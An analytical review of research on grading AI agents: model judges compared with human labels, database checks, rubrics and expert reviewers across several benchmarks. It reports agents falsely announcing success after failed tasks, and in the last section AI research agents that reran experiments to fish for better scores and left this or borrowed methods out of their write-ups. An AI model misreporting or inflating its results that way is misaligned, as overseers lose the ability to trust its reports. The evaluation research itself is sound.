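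The 39.9% is a share of all runs, although the paper's wording suggests a share of failed runs. In each row, the agreement rate and the two error rates add up to 100%. People marked 43.2% of runs as failed, so the judge's false-pass rate, as defined in the first section, is 39.9 / 43.2, or 92%.

The judge's 58.4% agreement is barely better than the 56.8% a grader would get by passing every run. Its recall is only about four points higher than its false-pass rate, so if one agent really led another by ten points, the judge's scores would show a lead of less than half a point.

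The state check misjudged 18% of runs, but its false passes and false fails largely cancelled out, so it gave a success rate of about 53%, close to the 57% from human annotators. The two annotators agreed on 84.2% of runs before discussing them, so some of the state check's apparent errors are probably errors in the human labels.

One of the annotators designed the study, and the other worked at the same company. They could not see the graders' verdicts, which kept them from drifting towards any grader, but they could still have misread the policy in the same way. They disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 runs and settled those cases in a meeting. The meeting did not create the gap between the graders, because the state check led the judge by 28 points on the runs where the annotators had independently agreed about task correctness, compared with 23 in the full sample.

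### Eleven forbidden changes

In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent changed the database when it should not have. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy, but the state check and the change check each caught every one.

The change check gets this perfect result by definition, because it flags changes that the task did not call for, and only runs with such a change belong to this group. People judged the decision about changing the database to be wrong in 53 runs altogether. The change check caught 24 of them, and the state check caught 40. In 25 of the 29 runs that the change check missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

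GPT-4.1 mini was a weak judge by November 2026. It had played the agent in half of the runs it graded and the customer in every run. It saw only the first 600 characters of each tool result and not the middle of long conversations, so a purchase date that decided the case might have been cut from what it read. Im therefore had three models grade the 120 runs again from the complete conversations.

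| Judge | Agreement on task correctness | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

Giving GPT-4.1 mini the complete conversations hardly helped, so missing text was not its main problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better, though it still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. When given the policy, it caught all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 runs that people had judged correct on all three questions. A judge that rejects most runs will catch most forbidden changes, so this result is weak evidence that it can recognize them.

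The paper does not report what GPT-5.6 Sol objected to in those 40 runs. Some objections may have been correct under a strict reading of the policy, because the annotators excused mistakes that the agent corrected before the conversation ended.

Eleven runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if the runs were independent, 6 passes out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%. They may not be independent, since several could come from the same task. The result for GPT-4.1 mini is more informative because 11 passes out of 11 imply a rate of at least about 70%.

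Im also reports that no judge was significantly better than the change check. On task correctness, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy runs from 14 points worse to 8 points better, so the judge and the check could easily differ by a useful amount. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the judge, because the change check uses some information about the correct answer, while the judge has to work out from the conversation whether a change was allowed.

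### No grader beat "compliant" every time

Policy compliance was the hardest question for the people as well. In the first round, the two annotators agreed on 65.0% of runs, with a kappa of 0.317. They then met and settled on a narrower criterion, under which a run complies if its final state does, even if the agent made and corrected a mistake earlier. When they labelled all 120 runs again, agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly to 0.306.

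Kappa fell because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often. The agreement expected by chance rose from about 49% to 63%, which cancelled the improvement.

Answering "compliant" for every run would have matched the final labels 68.8% of the time. The four graders matched them 59.5% to 67.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy matched 46.0%. Im sensibly doesn't rank the graders on compliance because the labels are so uncertain. Two people with the same policy document applied it so differently that a grader could hardly match the labels well, so these results don't show that judging compliance is impossible. Im suggests splitting the policy into clauses and checking each one against the events of a run.

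### A correct result after a skipped check

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) had already tried something similar in *Near-Miss*, where they looked for runs that end in the right state although the agent never checked whether its action was allowed. For example, a customer might say they booked this morning and ask to cancel under the 24-hour rule. If the agent cancels without looking up the booking and the customer was telling the truth, the final database is correct and the run passes the state check. The same behaviour would let a dishonest customer cancel any ticket.

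The method has four steps:

1. A language model turns the policy into short programs, which look up the facts that each kind of change depends on and test the policy's conditions.
2. For every change that an agent made, the researchers run the matching programs and note which lookups they need.
3. More code searches the earlier part of the trajectory for each lookup, or for another that would have returned the same fact.
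4. If a lookup is missing and the final database is nevertheless correct, the run counts as a near-miss.

Rabinovich and colleagues tested six agents on a corrected edition of the airline tasks, with 200 runs each. Near-misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed the database. Im cites this as a share of the changes, but it is a share of runs, including runs that failed the state check. Based on the published figures, near-misses made up 7% to 16% of all the runs that passed the check, depending on the agent.

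The lookup that agents skipped most often was checking a flight's status before rebooking a customer onto it. The benchmark had no function for this, and the researchers added one. Agents could also get the status from a flight search, so the finding is not just a result of the missing function, but the rate of skipped checks depends on how strictly one reads the policy's requirement to check.

The detector's accuracy is hard to assess. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels perfectly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex for the same purpose had a precision of only 41% on one agent's runs and 35% on the other's. The team used the same labels to choose the better code and to calculate its perfect score, so the code may do worse on other agents.

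*PolicyGuide* (2026) applied a similar measure to individual changes instead of runs. In runs that passed, 25.4% of a plain agent's changes on the airline tasks and 47.6% on the retail tasks lacked a required lookup. The outcomes were right, so these runs are not false passes in the sense used so far, but they show that a pass from the state check is weak evidence that an agent follows the procedure.

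### Agents that announce success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied the opposite kind of run, in which the agent reports a success that the state check rejects. For instance, an agent might promise a $686 refund when the database contains no refund. Advani collected 9,876 public runs by eight models from the τ²-bench leaderboard. Of these, 1,730 had failed the state check, and in 616 of those (36%) the agent claimed in its last message that the job was done.

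Advani found these messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been", and excluding those with phrases such as "I cannot". A person classified 200 of the failed runs before seeing the search result, and agreed with it on 91.5% of them.

Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then tried to tell the false claims from real successes. Each judge was scored on the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false claim, so guessing would score 0.5. Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, when the agent's last message was removed. It scored 0.58 with the complete conversation, and 0.63 when it was also given the task's specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken.

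A list of the correct actions helped surprisingly little. This may be partly because some of the 616 claims were true. Agents normally report success when they have done the job, so any run the state check wrongly failed would probably be included in the 616. In Im's sample, people judged nearly a quarter of the runs that failed the state check to be successes. The proportion may be different for stronger agents, but people in Advani's study checked only what the last message said, and nobody checked whether the tasks had really failed. The judges were also fairly old models.

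False claims made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Judges were more likely to pass a failed run if the agent claimed success than if it admitted failure. A judge will therefore probably have a higher false-pass rate on Qwen's runs than on GPT-5.2's. In the first section's invented example, a difference of this kind put the weaker of two agents ahead.

Advani's detector, a simple classifier trained on word counts, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged a tenth of the runs, it found 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge, and half of its flags were correct. Its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. The detector is useful for deciding which runs a person should read first, but it relies on how failed runs in one domain tend to be worded and does not check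 what happened.

The paper also reports that judges do badly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate personal apps, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The test compared agents that falsely reported success with agents that honestly reported failure, using the judge's answers on whether each had completed its task. Both groups had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5. The best judge's score of 0.54 therefore doesn't show that it judged poorly.

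### AgentJudgeBench: judging a plan of tool calls

In a larger study, *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested systematically whether a reference answer makes a judge more accurate. They generated 3,808 artificial office tasks, each with 8 to 19 available tools and a reference answer of two to five tool calls. They rewrote each request in easy, medium and hard versions, making the wording vaguer at each level but keeping the same reference answer. Five models acting as the agent wrote out all their calls in advance. The calls were never executed, so these are plans rather than full agent runs.

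A program gave each plan four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Tool selection** falls for every missing or extra tool.
- **Parameter structure** depends on whether each call has the right argument names.
- **Sequence** is the share of positions at which the plan has the same tool as the reference answer.
- **Coverage** is the share of the required tools that appear in the plan.

The program doesn't check argument values, so a plan to refund $5 gets the same score as a plan to refund $500. In τ²-bench, the state check would catch that mistake.

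Six judges then scored each plan on the same four measures as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the reference answer and once without it. Their "alignment" is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between their scores and the program's.

One task shows the limits of using the program as the standard. A user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual for them. In the reference answer, the first call checks the time of the purchase, the second checks the amount, and the third combines the results. Llama 3.3 70B planned the same three calls but put the amount first. The program gave the plan a third of the marks for sequence, because only the last call was in the expected position, while the judge QwQ-32B gave it full marks. The judge seems plainly right, because the first two calls do not depend on each other, though Verma and colleagues call this a genuine ambiguity. The judge's alignment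 on this task was nevertheless only 83%.

### With and without the reference answer

The table shows each judge's alignment, averaged over the five agents. The last row shows the alignment a judge would get by giving every plan full marks, which equals the average score the program gave the plans.

| Judge | Easy, with reference | Easy, without | Hard, with reference | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
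| QwQ-32B | 92.3 | 90.6 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4 | 90.4 | 82.7 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 80.2 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.4 | 91.0 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.5 | 89.6 | 80.9 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 | 90.7 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| *Full marks every time* | *88.9* | *88.9* | *75.5* | *75.5* |

Without the reference answer, the six judges perform almost the same on hard tasks. Verma and colleagues describe a ceiling of 77% to 82% that a more capable judge cannot exceed. Results for individual agents, however, range from 69% to 85% and largely follow the quality of the agent's plans.

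The last row suggests a simpler explanation for part of the ceiling, which is the wording of the prompt. It told the judges to give full marks unless they saw a clear violation, and they mostly did, which left them only two to four points above a judge that never deducts anything. When the researchers changed the default score to 0.5, alignment on hard tasks rose by at most one point for three of the agents, but by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 for SmolLM3-3B, the two smallest.

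Average alignment was 8 points lower on hard tasks than on easy ones with the reference answer, and 12 points lower without it. The full-marks row falls by 13 points, so most of the 12-point drop without the reference reflects worse plans. The reference answers may also be less reliable for the hard versions. Three models checked a sample of the rewritten requests, and all three agreed in only 77% of cases that the hard version still required the same tools.

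### Why the reference answer made some judges worse

On hard tasks, the reference answer raised alignment for every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro. On easy tasks, it lowered alignment for four of the six judges, with the largest drop, 5.6 points, for Gemini. The drop was greatest on sequence, where Gemini's alignment over the main set of results was 64% with the reference answer and 80% without it.

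The paper attributes this to over-anchoring, meaning the judge relies too much on the reference answer, but it gives two incompatible accounts of how this happens. In the main text, judges mark down plans that order the calls differently but work just as well. In the appendix, Gemini's scores are too high. In one example, the plan omits the last of three required steps, and Gemini calls the sequence logical because the first two match the reference answer. Without the reference, Gemini deducts half a mark, although for the wrong reason.

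Both errors probably occur, but only strictness can explain the results on easy tasks. A judge whose only fault was generosity could never do worse than one that always gives full marks. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B all did worse than that when given the reference answer, so they must have deducted marks that the program had awarded. A different order doesn't fully explain this, because the program also deducts marks when the order differs.

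To test the anchoring idea, the researchers gave two judges a reference answer from an unrelated task. QwQ-32B scored about the same as it did with no reference answer, which suggests that it ignored the unrelated one. On medium and hard tasks, Gemini scored exactly the same with the unrelated answer as with the correct one, about six points lower than with no reference answer.

The presence of a reference answer seems to have made Gemini stricter, whatever the answer contained. Verma and colleagues instead take the result as confirmation of "pure anchoring". But a judge that really compared the plan with an unrelated answer would have found nearly every tool wrong, and its alignment would have fallen sharply. Gemini's alignment stayed at 79% on hard tasks.

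This contrasts with the maths questions in the first section, where GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers once it had a solution to compare them with. A judge can check a maths answer by comparing two numbers because there is only one correct result, but a request for several tool calls often has more than one good plan, so the judge also has to decide which differences matter.

### What a rubric added

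Verma and colleagues also compared their detailed prompt, which defines each of the four scores, with a short one that only asks for the scores. When Qwen3-32B judged the plans of Llama 3.3 70B, the detailed prompt raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points. When QwQ-32B judged a much weaker agent, SmolLM3-3B, the detailed prompt raised it by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but the short prompt was 0.8 points better on hard tasks.

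Some of that gain must come from giving the judge the program's conventions. The detailed prompt includes instructions to ignore argument values, to prefer full marks, and even to assume that the program is the ground truth. Following these instructions will make the judge match the program more closely, but won't necessarily make it better at recognising a good plan.

Other changes made little difference. Letting QwQ-32B reason before answering changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points, and varying the randomness of a judge's output changed that judge's alignment by at most 0.6 points. Averaging all six judges did not beat the best single judge, which is what one would expect if the judges make the same mistakes.

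### One annotator who had seen the scores

All these comparisons treat the program as correct. To test the program, one person reviewed its four scores for each of 120 plans for hard tasks and agreed with 92.7% of the 480 scores. Agreement was 98.3% on coverage, 97.5% on sequence and 92.5% on tool selection, but only 82.5% on parameter structure. Most of the disagreements on parameter structure were about extra arguments that the tool allows but the reference answer does not contain.

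The annotator saw the program's scores and the reference answer before deciding, and only had to agree or disagree, so the verdicts are not human reference labels in the strict sense. The high agreement on sequence is particularly doubtful. Harmless reorderings like the one in the purchase example may have been rare in the sample, or the annotator may have accepted the program's rule without asking whether the order mattered. There was no second annotator to help settle this.

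The review therefore supports using the program to check whether a plan resembles the reference answer. It is weaker evidence that the program can be used to identify good plans, and it provides no evidence about whether the arguments had the right values.

Verma and colleagues also use the 35 scores that the annotator rejected to rank the judges by agreement with a person. GPT-OSS-120B comes first, and QwQ-32B falls from first place to third. But replacing 35 of 480 scores can change a judge's average by at most 7.3 points, and the paper reports drops of 7.5 to 10.2 points for four of the six judges. The calculation it describes cannot produce drops that large, so its advice to choose GPT-OSS-120B for agreement with people has little support.

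## Software projects, professional work and research: rubrics and expert reviewers

A database check works for customer service because a booking is either cancelled or it isn't. A small machine learning project, a financial analysis or a research paper has no single correct end state. Many different results would be acceptable, and professionals disagree about which ones are. These benchmarks therefore use paid experts to grade the results, or a model judge that imitates the experts. Some also split each task into a rubric, a list of requirements that a grader can check one at a time.

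### DevAI and a judge that can open files

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a judge that is itself an agent. The paper, which first appeared in October 2024, also introduced DevAI, a benchmark for testing the idea. Its 55 tasks each ask an agent to build a small AI program, and together they have 365 requirements. One such task is to follow a blog post and write a script that generates images with the word "FUTURE" hidden in them. The script and images must be in particular folders, and the images must actually contain the word.

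An ordinary model judge answers from the material in its prompt, while the agent judge examines the project in steps. It maps the files and how they depend on each other, finds and opens the file that a requirement refers to (even if it is an image or a video), and looks up relevant parts of the trajectory. It then decides whether the tested agent met the requirement.

Zhuge and colleagues added these abilities one at a time while judging the work of an agent called OpenHands. Agreement with people was 65% when the judge could only ask the question. It rose to 76% with the map, 82% when the judge could also read files and 90% when it could locate the right one. Looking up the trajectory did not raise agreement further for this agent. They dropped a memory of earlier verdicts because one wrong verdict tended to cause more.

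Three experts supplied the reference labels. Working separately, they first graded the work of three agents, which took 58 hours, and pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. They then spent another 28.5 hours debating until they reached a consensus on every requirement. The table shows how often each grader matched that consensus. The first row, calculated from the consensus results, shows how a grader that marks every requirement as unmet would score.

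| Grader | MetaGPT's work | GPT-Pilot's work | OpenHands' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *"Unmet" every time* | *78%* | *55%* | *57%* |
| Ordinary judge, no trajectory | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| Ordinary judge, with trajectory | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Agent judge, no trajectory | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Agent judge, with trajectory | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| Best annotator | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| Middle annotator | 92% | 87% | 89% |
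| Weakest annotator | 83% | 76% | 78% |
| Majority vote of the three | 95% | 94% | 94% |

Without the trajectory, the ordinary judge barely improved on the first row for OpenHands. The published percentages imply that it passed only about 17% of the requirements that people considered met, while the agent judge passed about 89%. The ordinary judge probably failed the others wrongly because it never found the evidence. Most judges of web runs in 2025 made the opposite error, passing work that should have failed. With the trajectory, the ordinary judge passed more requirements. On MetaGPT's work it then passed 29%, against 22% for the experts, and agreed with them less often than a grader that always answers "unmet".

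Zhuge and colleagues conclude that the agent judge is more reliable than a single human. It beats the average of the three annotators, but the weakest annotator lowers that average a lot. With trajectories, the judge does about as well as the middle annotator. Without them, it does worse than that annotator on two of the three agents. The researchers had to collect the trajectories by hand, which they call nearly impossible in practice.

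The comparison is also biased towards the annotators in one way and towards the judge in another. Each annotator took part in the debate that produced the consensus, so their first verdicts had some influence on the standard, while the judge's had none. The researchers chose the judge's components by how well they worked on these same tasks, which favors the judge. The consensus looks sound. Ten more experts graded seven randomly chosen tasks, and their majority vote matched it 95% of the time.

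The judge cost about $31 and took two hours, compared with 86.5 hours of expert time, which the paper prices at roughly $1,300.

### One early error can change everything after it

Under DevAI's stricter scoring, a requirement counts only if the agent also met the requirements it depends on. A chart of the results, for example, counts only if the agent also loaded the data and trained the model. A false fail on an early requirement therefore also fails everything that depends on it, and a false pass can let later requirements count when they shouldn't.

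When requirements were scored independently, GPT-Pilot met 45% of them according to the experts and 53% according to the agent judge without trajectories. When dependencies between requirements were included, the figures were 29% and 40%, so the gap grew from 8 points to 11. The experts' scores for GPT-Pilot and OpenHands were then practically tied at 29%, but the judge scored GPT-Pilot 13 points higher than OpenHands. The judge also counted three tasks as fully solved by GPT-Pilot, while the experts counted one. The judge agreed with the experts on 84% of individual requirements, but this was not enough to establish which of the two agents was better.

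DevAI's requirements may also be relatively easy to judge. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, criticizes DevAI for focusing on whether programs run and produce output in the right format while neglecting the overall quality of the engineering. A judge can check much of this output by opening a folder and finding the images in it, but would have a harder time deciding whether a program is well designed.

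### PaperBench: a research paper as a tree of requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) applied rubrics to a much larger task. An agent gets one of 20 machine learning papers from the 2024 ICML conference and has to replicate its experiments without using the original code. It must also write a script that runs everything. The benchmark afterwards copies the agent's work to a fresh machine and runs the script there, so that the agent can't just type in the right numbers.

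Each paper's rubric is a tree that divides the paper's whole contribution into its main experiments, and those into increasingly specific parts. The branches end in requirements that an expert who knows the paper could check in under 15 minutes. The rubrics contain 8,316 of these requirements, an average of 416 per paper. One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, which the agent never sees.

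Each requirement at the end of a branch belongs to one of three types:

- **Code development**: the code appears to implement some part of the method correctly. The judge reads the source code.
- **Execution**: a particular experiment ran. The judge also gets the log from the fresh machine.
- **Result match**: the output supports a particular finding of the paper. The judge gets the log and the output files but not the source code.

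The grader passes or fails each requirement. The score of any part of the tree is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it. Take an invented paper with a main experiment of weight 3 and a smaller follow-up experiment of weight 1:

| Part of the paper | Requirement | Weight within its part | Met? | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Code is correct | 2 | Yes | 30% |
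| Main experiment | Experiment ran | 1 | Yes | 15% |
| Main experiment | Result matches | 2 | No | 30% |
| Follow-up | Code is correct | 1 | Yes | 12.5% |
| Follow-up | Experiment ran | 1 | No | 12.5% |

The main experiment scores (2 + 1) / 5 = 60%, and the follow-up scores 1 / 2 = 50%. The total is therefore

(3 × 60% + 1 × 50%) / 4 = 57.5%.

Now suppose the judge gets two of the five requirements wrong. If it fails the correct code in the main experiment and passes the result that doesn't match, the two errors cancel, because each is worth 30% of the total. The score stays at 57.5%. If it passes both of the unmet requirements instead, the score becomes 100%. The judge's accuracy on single requirements is 60% in both cases. In general,

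reported score − true score = weight of the false passes − weight of the false fails.

Random errors average out over a rubric with hundreds of requirements. If a judge gets 17% of 416 equally weighted requirements wrong, and its errors are independent and equally likely to raise or lower the score, they would typically shift the score by only about two points. Errors that mostly raise or mostly lower the score don't average out, however many requirements there are. Errors may also cluster, because the judge reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant. Leaving out an important file could spoil its verdict on every requirement that depends on it.

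### JudgeEval: testing the judge on graded attempts

Grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues use a model judge for all their published scores. To test the judge, they built JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers. They wrote these from scratch or altered the papers' original code, then graded every requirement by hand.

| Judge's model | F1 | Cost per paper |
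|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge, which was nearly as good as o1 at a twelfth of the cost. Its F1 of 0.83 seems to justify the paper's description of it as a "reasonable stand-in" for a human judge, but gives little indication of how far off the published scores are.

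If the judge wrongly passed 17% of unmet requirements and wrongly failed 17% of met ones, which would fit its 83% accuracy on JudgeEval, an agent that truly earned 21% would score 0.21 × 0.83 + 0.79 × 0.17 = 31%. This uses the formula from the first section, with requirements in place of runs. Those error rates can't apply to the agents in the main experiment, because every agent would then score at least 17%, and four of the six models scored 6.0% or less. The lowest scored 2.6%, so the judge must have wrongly passed less than about 3% of that model's unmet requirements, by weight.

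The weak agents' work was probably easier to grade than the attempts in JudgeEval. Many agents gave up early, and an attempt without the required script automatically gets zero for every execution and result requirement. So JudgeEval's error rates don't apply to these scores, and probably overstate the judge's errors on the worst attempts. The size and direction of the error are uncertain for the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 21.0%. Hand-grading a few of that agent's attempts would have tested the judge more directly.

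PaperBench also has a cheaper version, which grades only whether the code looks correct, without running it. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same scaffold. A gap is expected, because writing code is easier than reproducing a result. But the correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48, so the code-only score is a poor guide to the full score.

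### GDPval: professionals compare two pieces of work

Rubrics are less suited to work whose quality is partly a matter of taste, such as a slide deck. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. A task takes a professional about seven hours and might produce a spreadsheet, a legal document, a presentation or an engineering drawing.

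Other professionals from the same occupation graded the work on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. They received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, and ranked the pieces of work. The main score is how often a model's work won or tied against the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%.

The comparisons were only partly blind. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style, which could still identify a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader biased for or against AI could therefore often have recognised its work and scored it accordingly.

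Each model produced three answers to each task, and three people graded each answer. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking more than an hour, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

### What 66% agreement means

Agreement between the automated grader and experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the human as 0, and define agreement between two graders as 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores. For example, if an expert prefers the model's work and the grader calls a tie, their agreement is 0.5.

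A grader could do quite well on this measure without opening the files. Always calling a tie would score at least 50%, and always picking the human's work would score at least 52% on Claude Opus 4.1, because the experts preferred the human in 52.4% of those comparisons. For a weaker model that won only a quarter of the time, with no ties, always picking the human would score 75%. Agreement was highest for the least capable models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. An average over models of very different ability is therefore hard to interpret, and a separate figure for close competitors would be more useful.

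The grader agreed less with experts when it assessed the work of OpenAI's own stronger models. The paper links this to the known tendency of models to favour their own answers. That is plausible, but lower agreement alone doesn't show whether the grader scored those models too high or too low.

The automated grader had no internet access, could run only Python, sometimes displayed documents in the wrong fonts and had trouble with sounds other than speech. OpenAI therefore marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable and left them out of the agreement figures. It still recommends human experts and doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for them.

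The 66% figure for GDPval applies to one grader and the models of 2025, so anyone using a model judge to rank newer models can't assume it still holds. Using a different judge, or grading agents whose work is closer to a professional's, would require new expert comparisons.

### Is agreement between experts a ceiling?

It is tempting to treat the experts' 70.8% as the best that any judge could achieve, which would put the automated grader only five points short of perfect. Whether that is right depends on how the experts disagree. Leaving ties aside, here are two extreme cases that both produce about 71% agreement:

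- On every comparison, 82.3% of experts prefer one piece of work and the rest prefer the other. Two random experts then agree 0.823² + 0.177² = 71% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random expert 82% of the time.
- On 42% of comparisons all experts agree, and on the other 58% they are evenly split. Two random experts agree 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 71% of the time, and no judge can do better than that.

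The ceiling for predicting a single expert's verdict is between 71% and 82%, so the automated grader could be 5 to 16 points below it. Reporting several experts' separate verdicts on each piece of work, not just their average, would narrow this range. On DevAI, many disagreements seem to have been individual mistakes that the other two annotators could correct, since the majority vote of three annotators matched the consensus about 94% of the time, compared with 87% for individual annotators.

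The ceiling also limits only how well a judge can predict experts' judgments. If half the experts overlook a wrong formula in a spreadsheet, a judge that catches it every time is right, even though this lowers its agreement with them. On questions of taste, there may be no correct answer beyond what the experts prefer.

Even a model judge that reached 71% would not be interchangeable with an expert, because its quirks are the same every time and remain in the score, while one expert's quirks largely disappear in an average over nearly 2,000 comparisons by many people. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. A judge that gave slightly less weight to layout than professionals do could change the ranking of those two models while agreeing with individual experts about as often as the experts agree with each other.

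### Research graded by people who had answered the question

Conference reviewing is the usual way to assess research, and it's noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

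Those two figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. A committee that rejected every paper would then have agreed with either real committee 75% of the time, as often as the real committees agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa between the real committees is about 0.33.

A developer can also submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. Kirgis and colleagues used another method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote it to review the agent's work. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

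They did this with two NeurIPS submissions, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting distribution shift in the inputs to a certain kind of model for tables. For each, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional computing credit. It completed the engineering almost entirely on its own, debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments.

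The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 out of 6 for the first and 1 out of 6 for the second. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study on tables, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, found the choice of experiments bizarre and the writing so hedged that it obscured what the agent had done.

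The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Members of the core research team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which the team discloses in the paper. Because the scores were so low and both reviewers were confident, bias is unlikely to have caused a good paper to be rejected, though it would matter more for a borderline one. The team released the reviews, and where possible the agents' work, so that others can check them. Two papers are still a very small sample, and they provide little evidence about research questions that need less creativity.

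### AI reviewers that never accepted

The same study contains something close to a test of a model judge that reads only the write-up. The agent could send its draft to a second model, which received only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the experts later named. For the study on tables, for example, it raised the same objection as Nguyen, that failure on six hand-designed statistics does not establish that no signal exists.

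It was milder than the experts, though, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers they considered clear rejections. It also listed the decisive flaws among many trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a better design. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

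Kirgis and colleagues find it somewhat promising that the reviewing model kept rejecting bad papers, but they recognise the limits of this result. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The model's false-pass rate on these drafts was zero, but its recall, the share of good papers it would pass, was not measured. Including the original authors' submissions, in the same format and without names, would have shown whether it could recognise good work.

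Developers and researchers already use language models to judge such work. MLR-Bench, a benchmark listed by Kirgis and colleagues, has language models score complete research manuscripts against a rubric. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic used a language model to judge whether Claude succeeded in open-ended coding sessions, and cited the rising success rate as evidence that AI is starting to improve itself.

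### Write-ups that leave out the failed runs

The agents in that study reported their negative results candidly, so a reader of the PDF could see how weak the evidence was. In October 2026 Epoch AI described agents whose write-ups were much less honest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an evaluation in which an agent has to invent a method for training a language model. The agent's method is compared with SDPO, a method that people had recently published and the first two models had never seen.

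GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but this fell to 15% after adjusting for its slower training and excluding improvements that didn't count. Fable 5's method achieved none of that gain.

Both models reported better numbers than that. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that even a useless method will score well by chance. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Both models' transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

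Owen and Bye don't report testing how a judge would have graded these projects from the write-ups alone. They do describe what each write-up contained, and those contents limit what a judge could have noticed.

| Problem | In the write-up | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| Sol repeated runs to get a better score | Not mentioned | Transcript |
| Fable 5 did the same | Mentioned in passing, for some metrics | Transcript |
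| Both relied on existing methods | Barely acknowledged | The models' reasoning and earlier research |
| GPT-6 Astra, tested later, built on SDPO itself | Not mentioned | Transcript and code |

Even an excellent judge would have found no evidence of Sol's reruns. It might have flagged that the number of runs was missing, as a good human reviewer would, but it could only have marked the work down for that omission, not for a known fault. A careful judge could have noticed Fable 5's passing mention. The borrowed ideas were easier to spot for any judge that knew the literature, and one trained on recent papers might have recognised SDPO in Astra's method.

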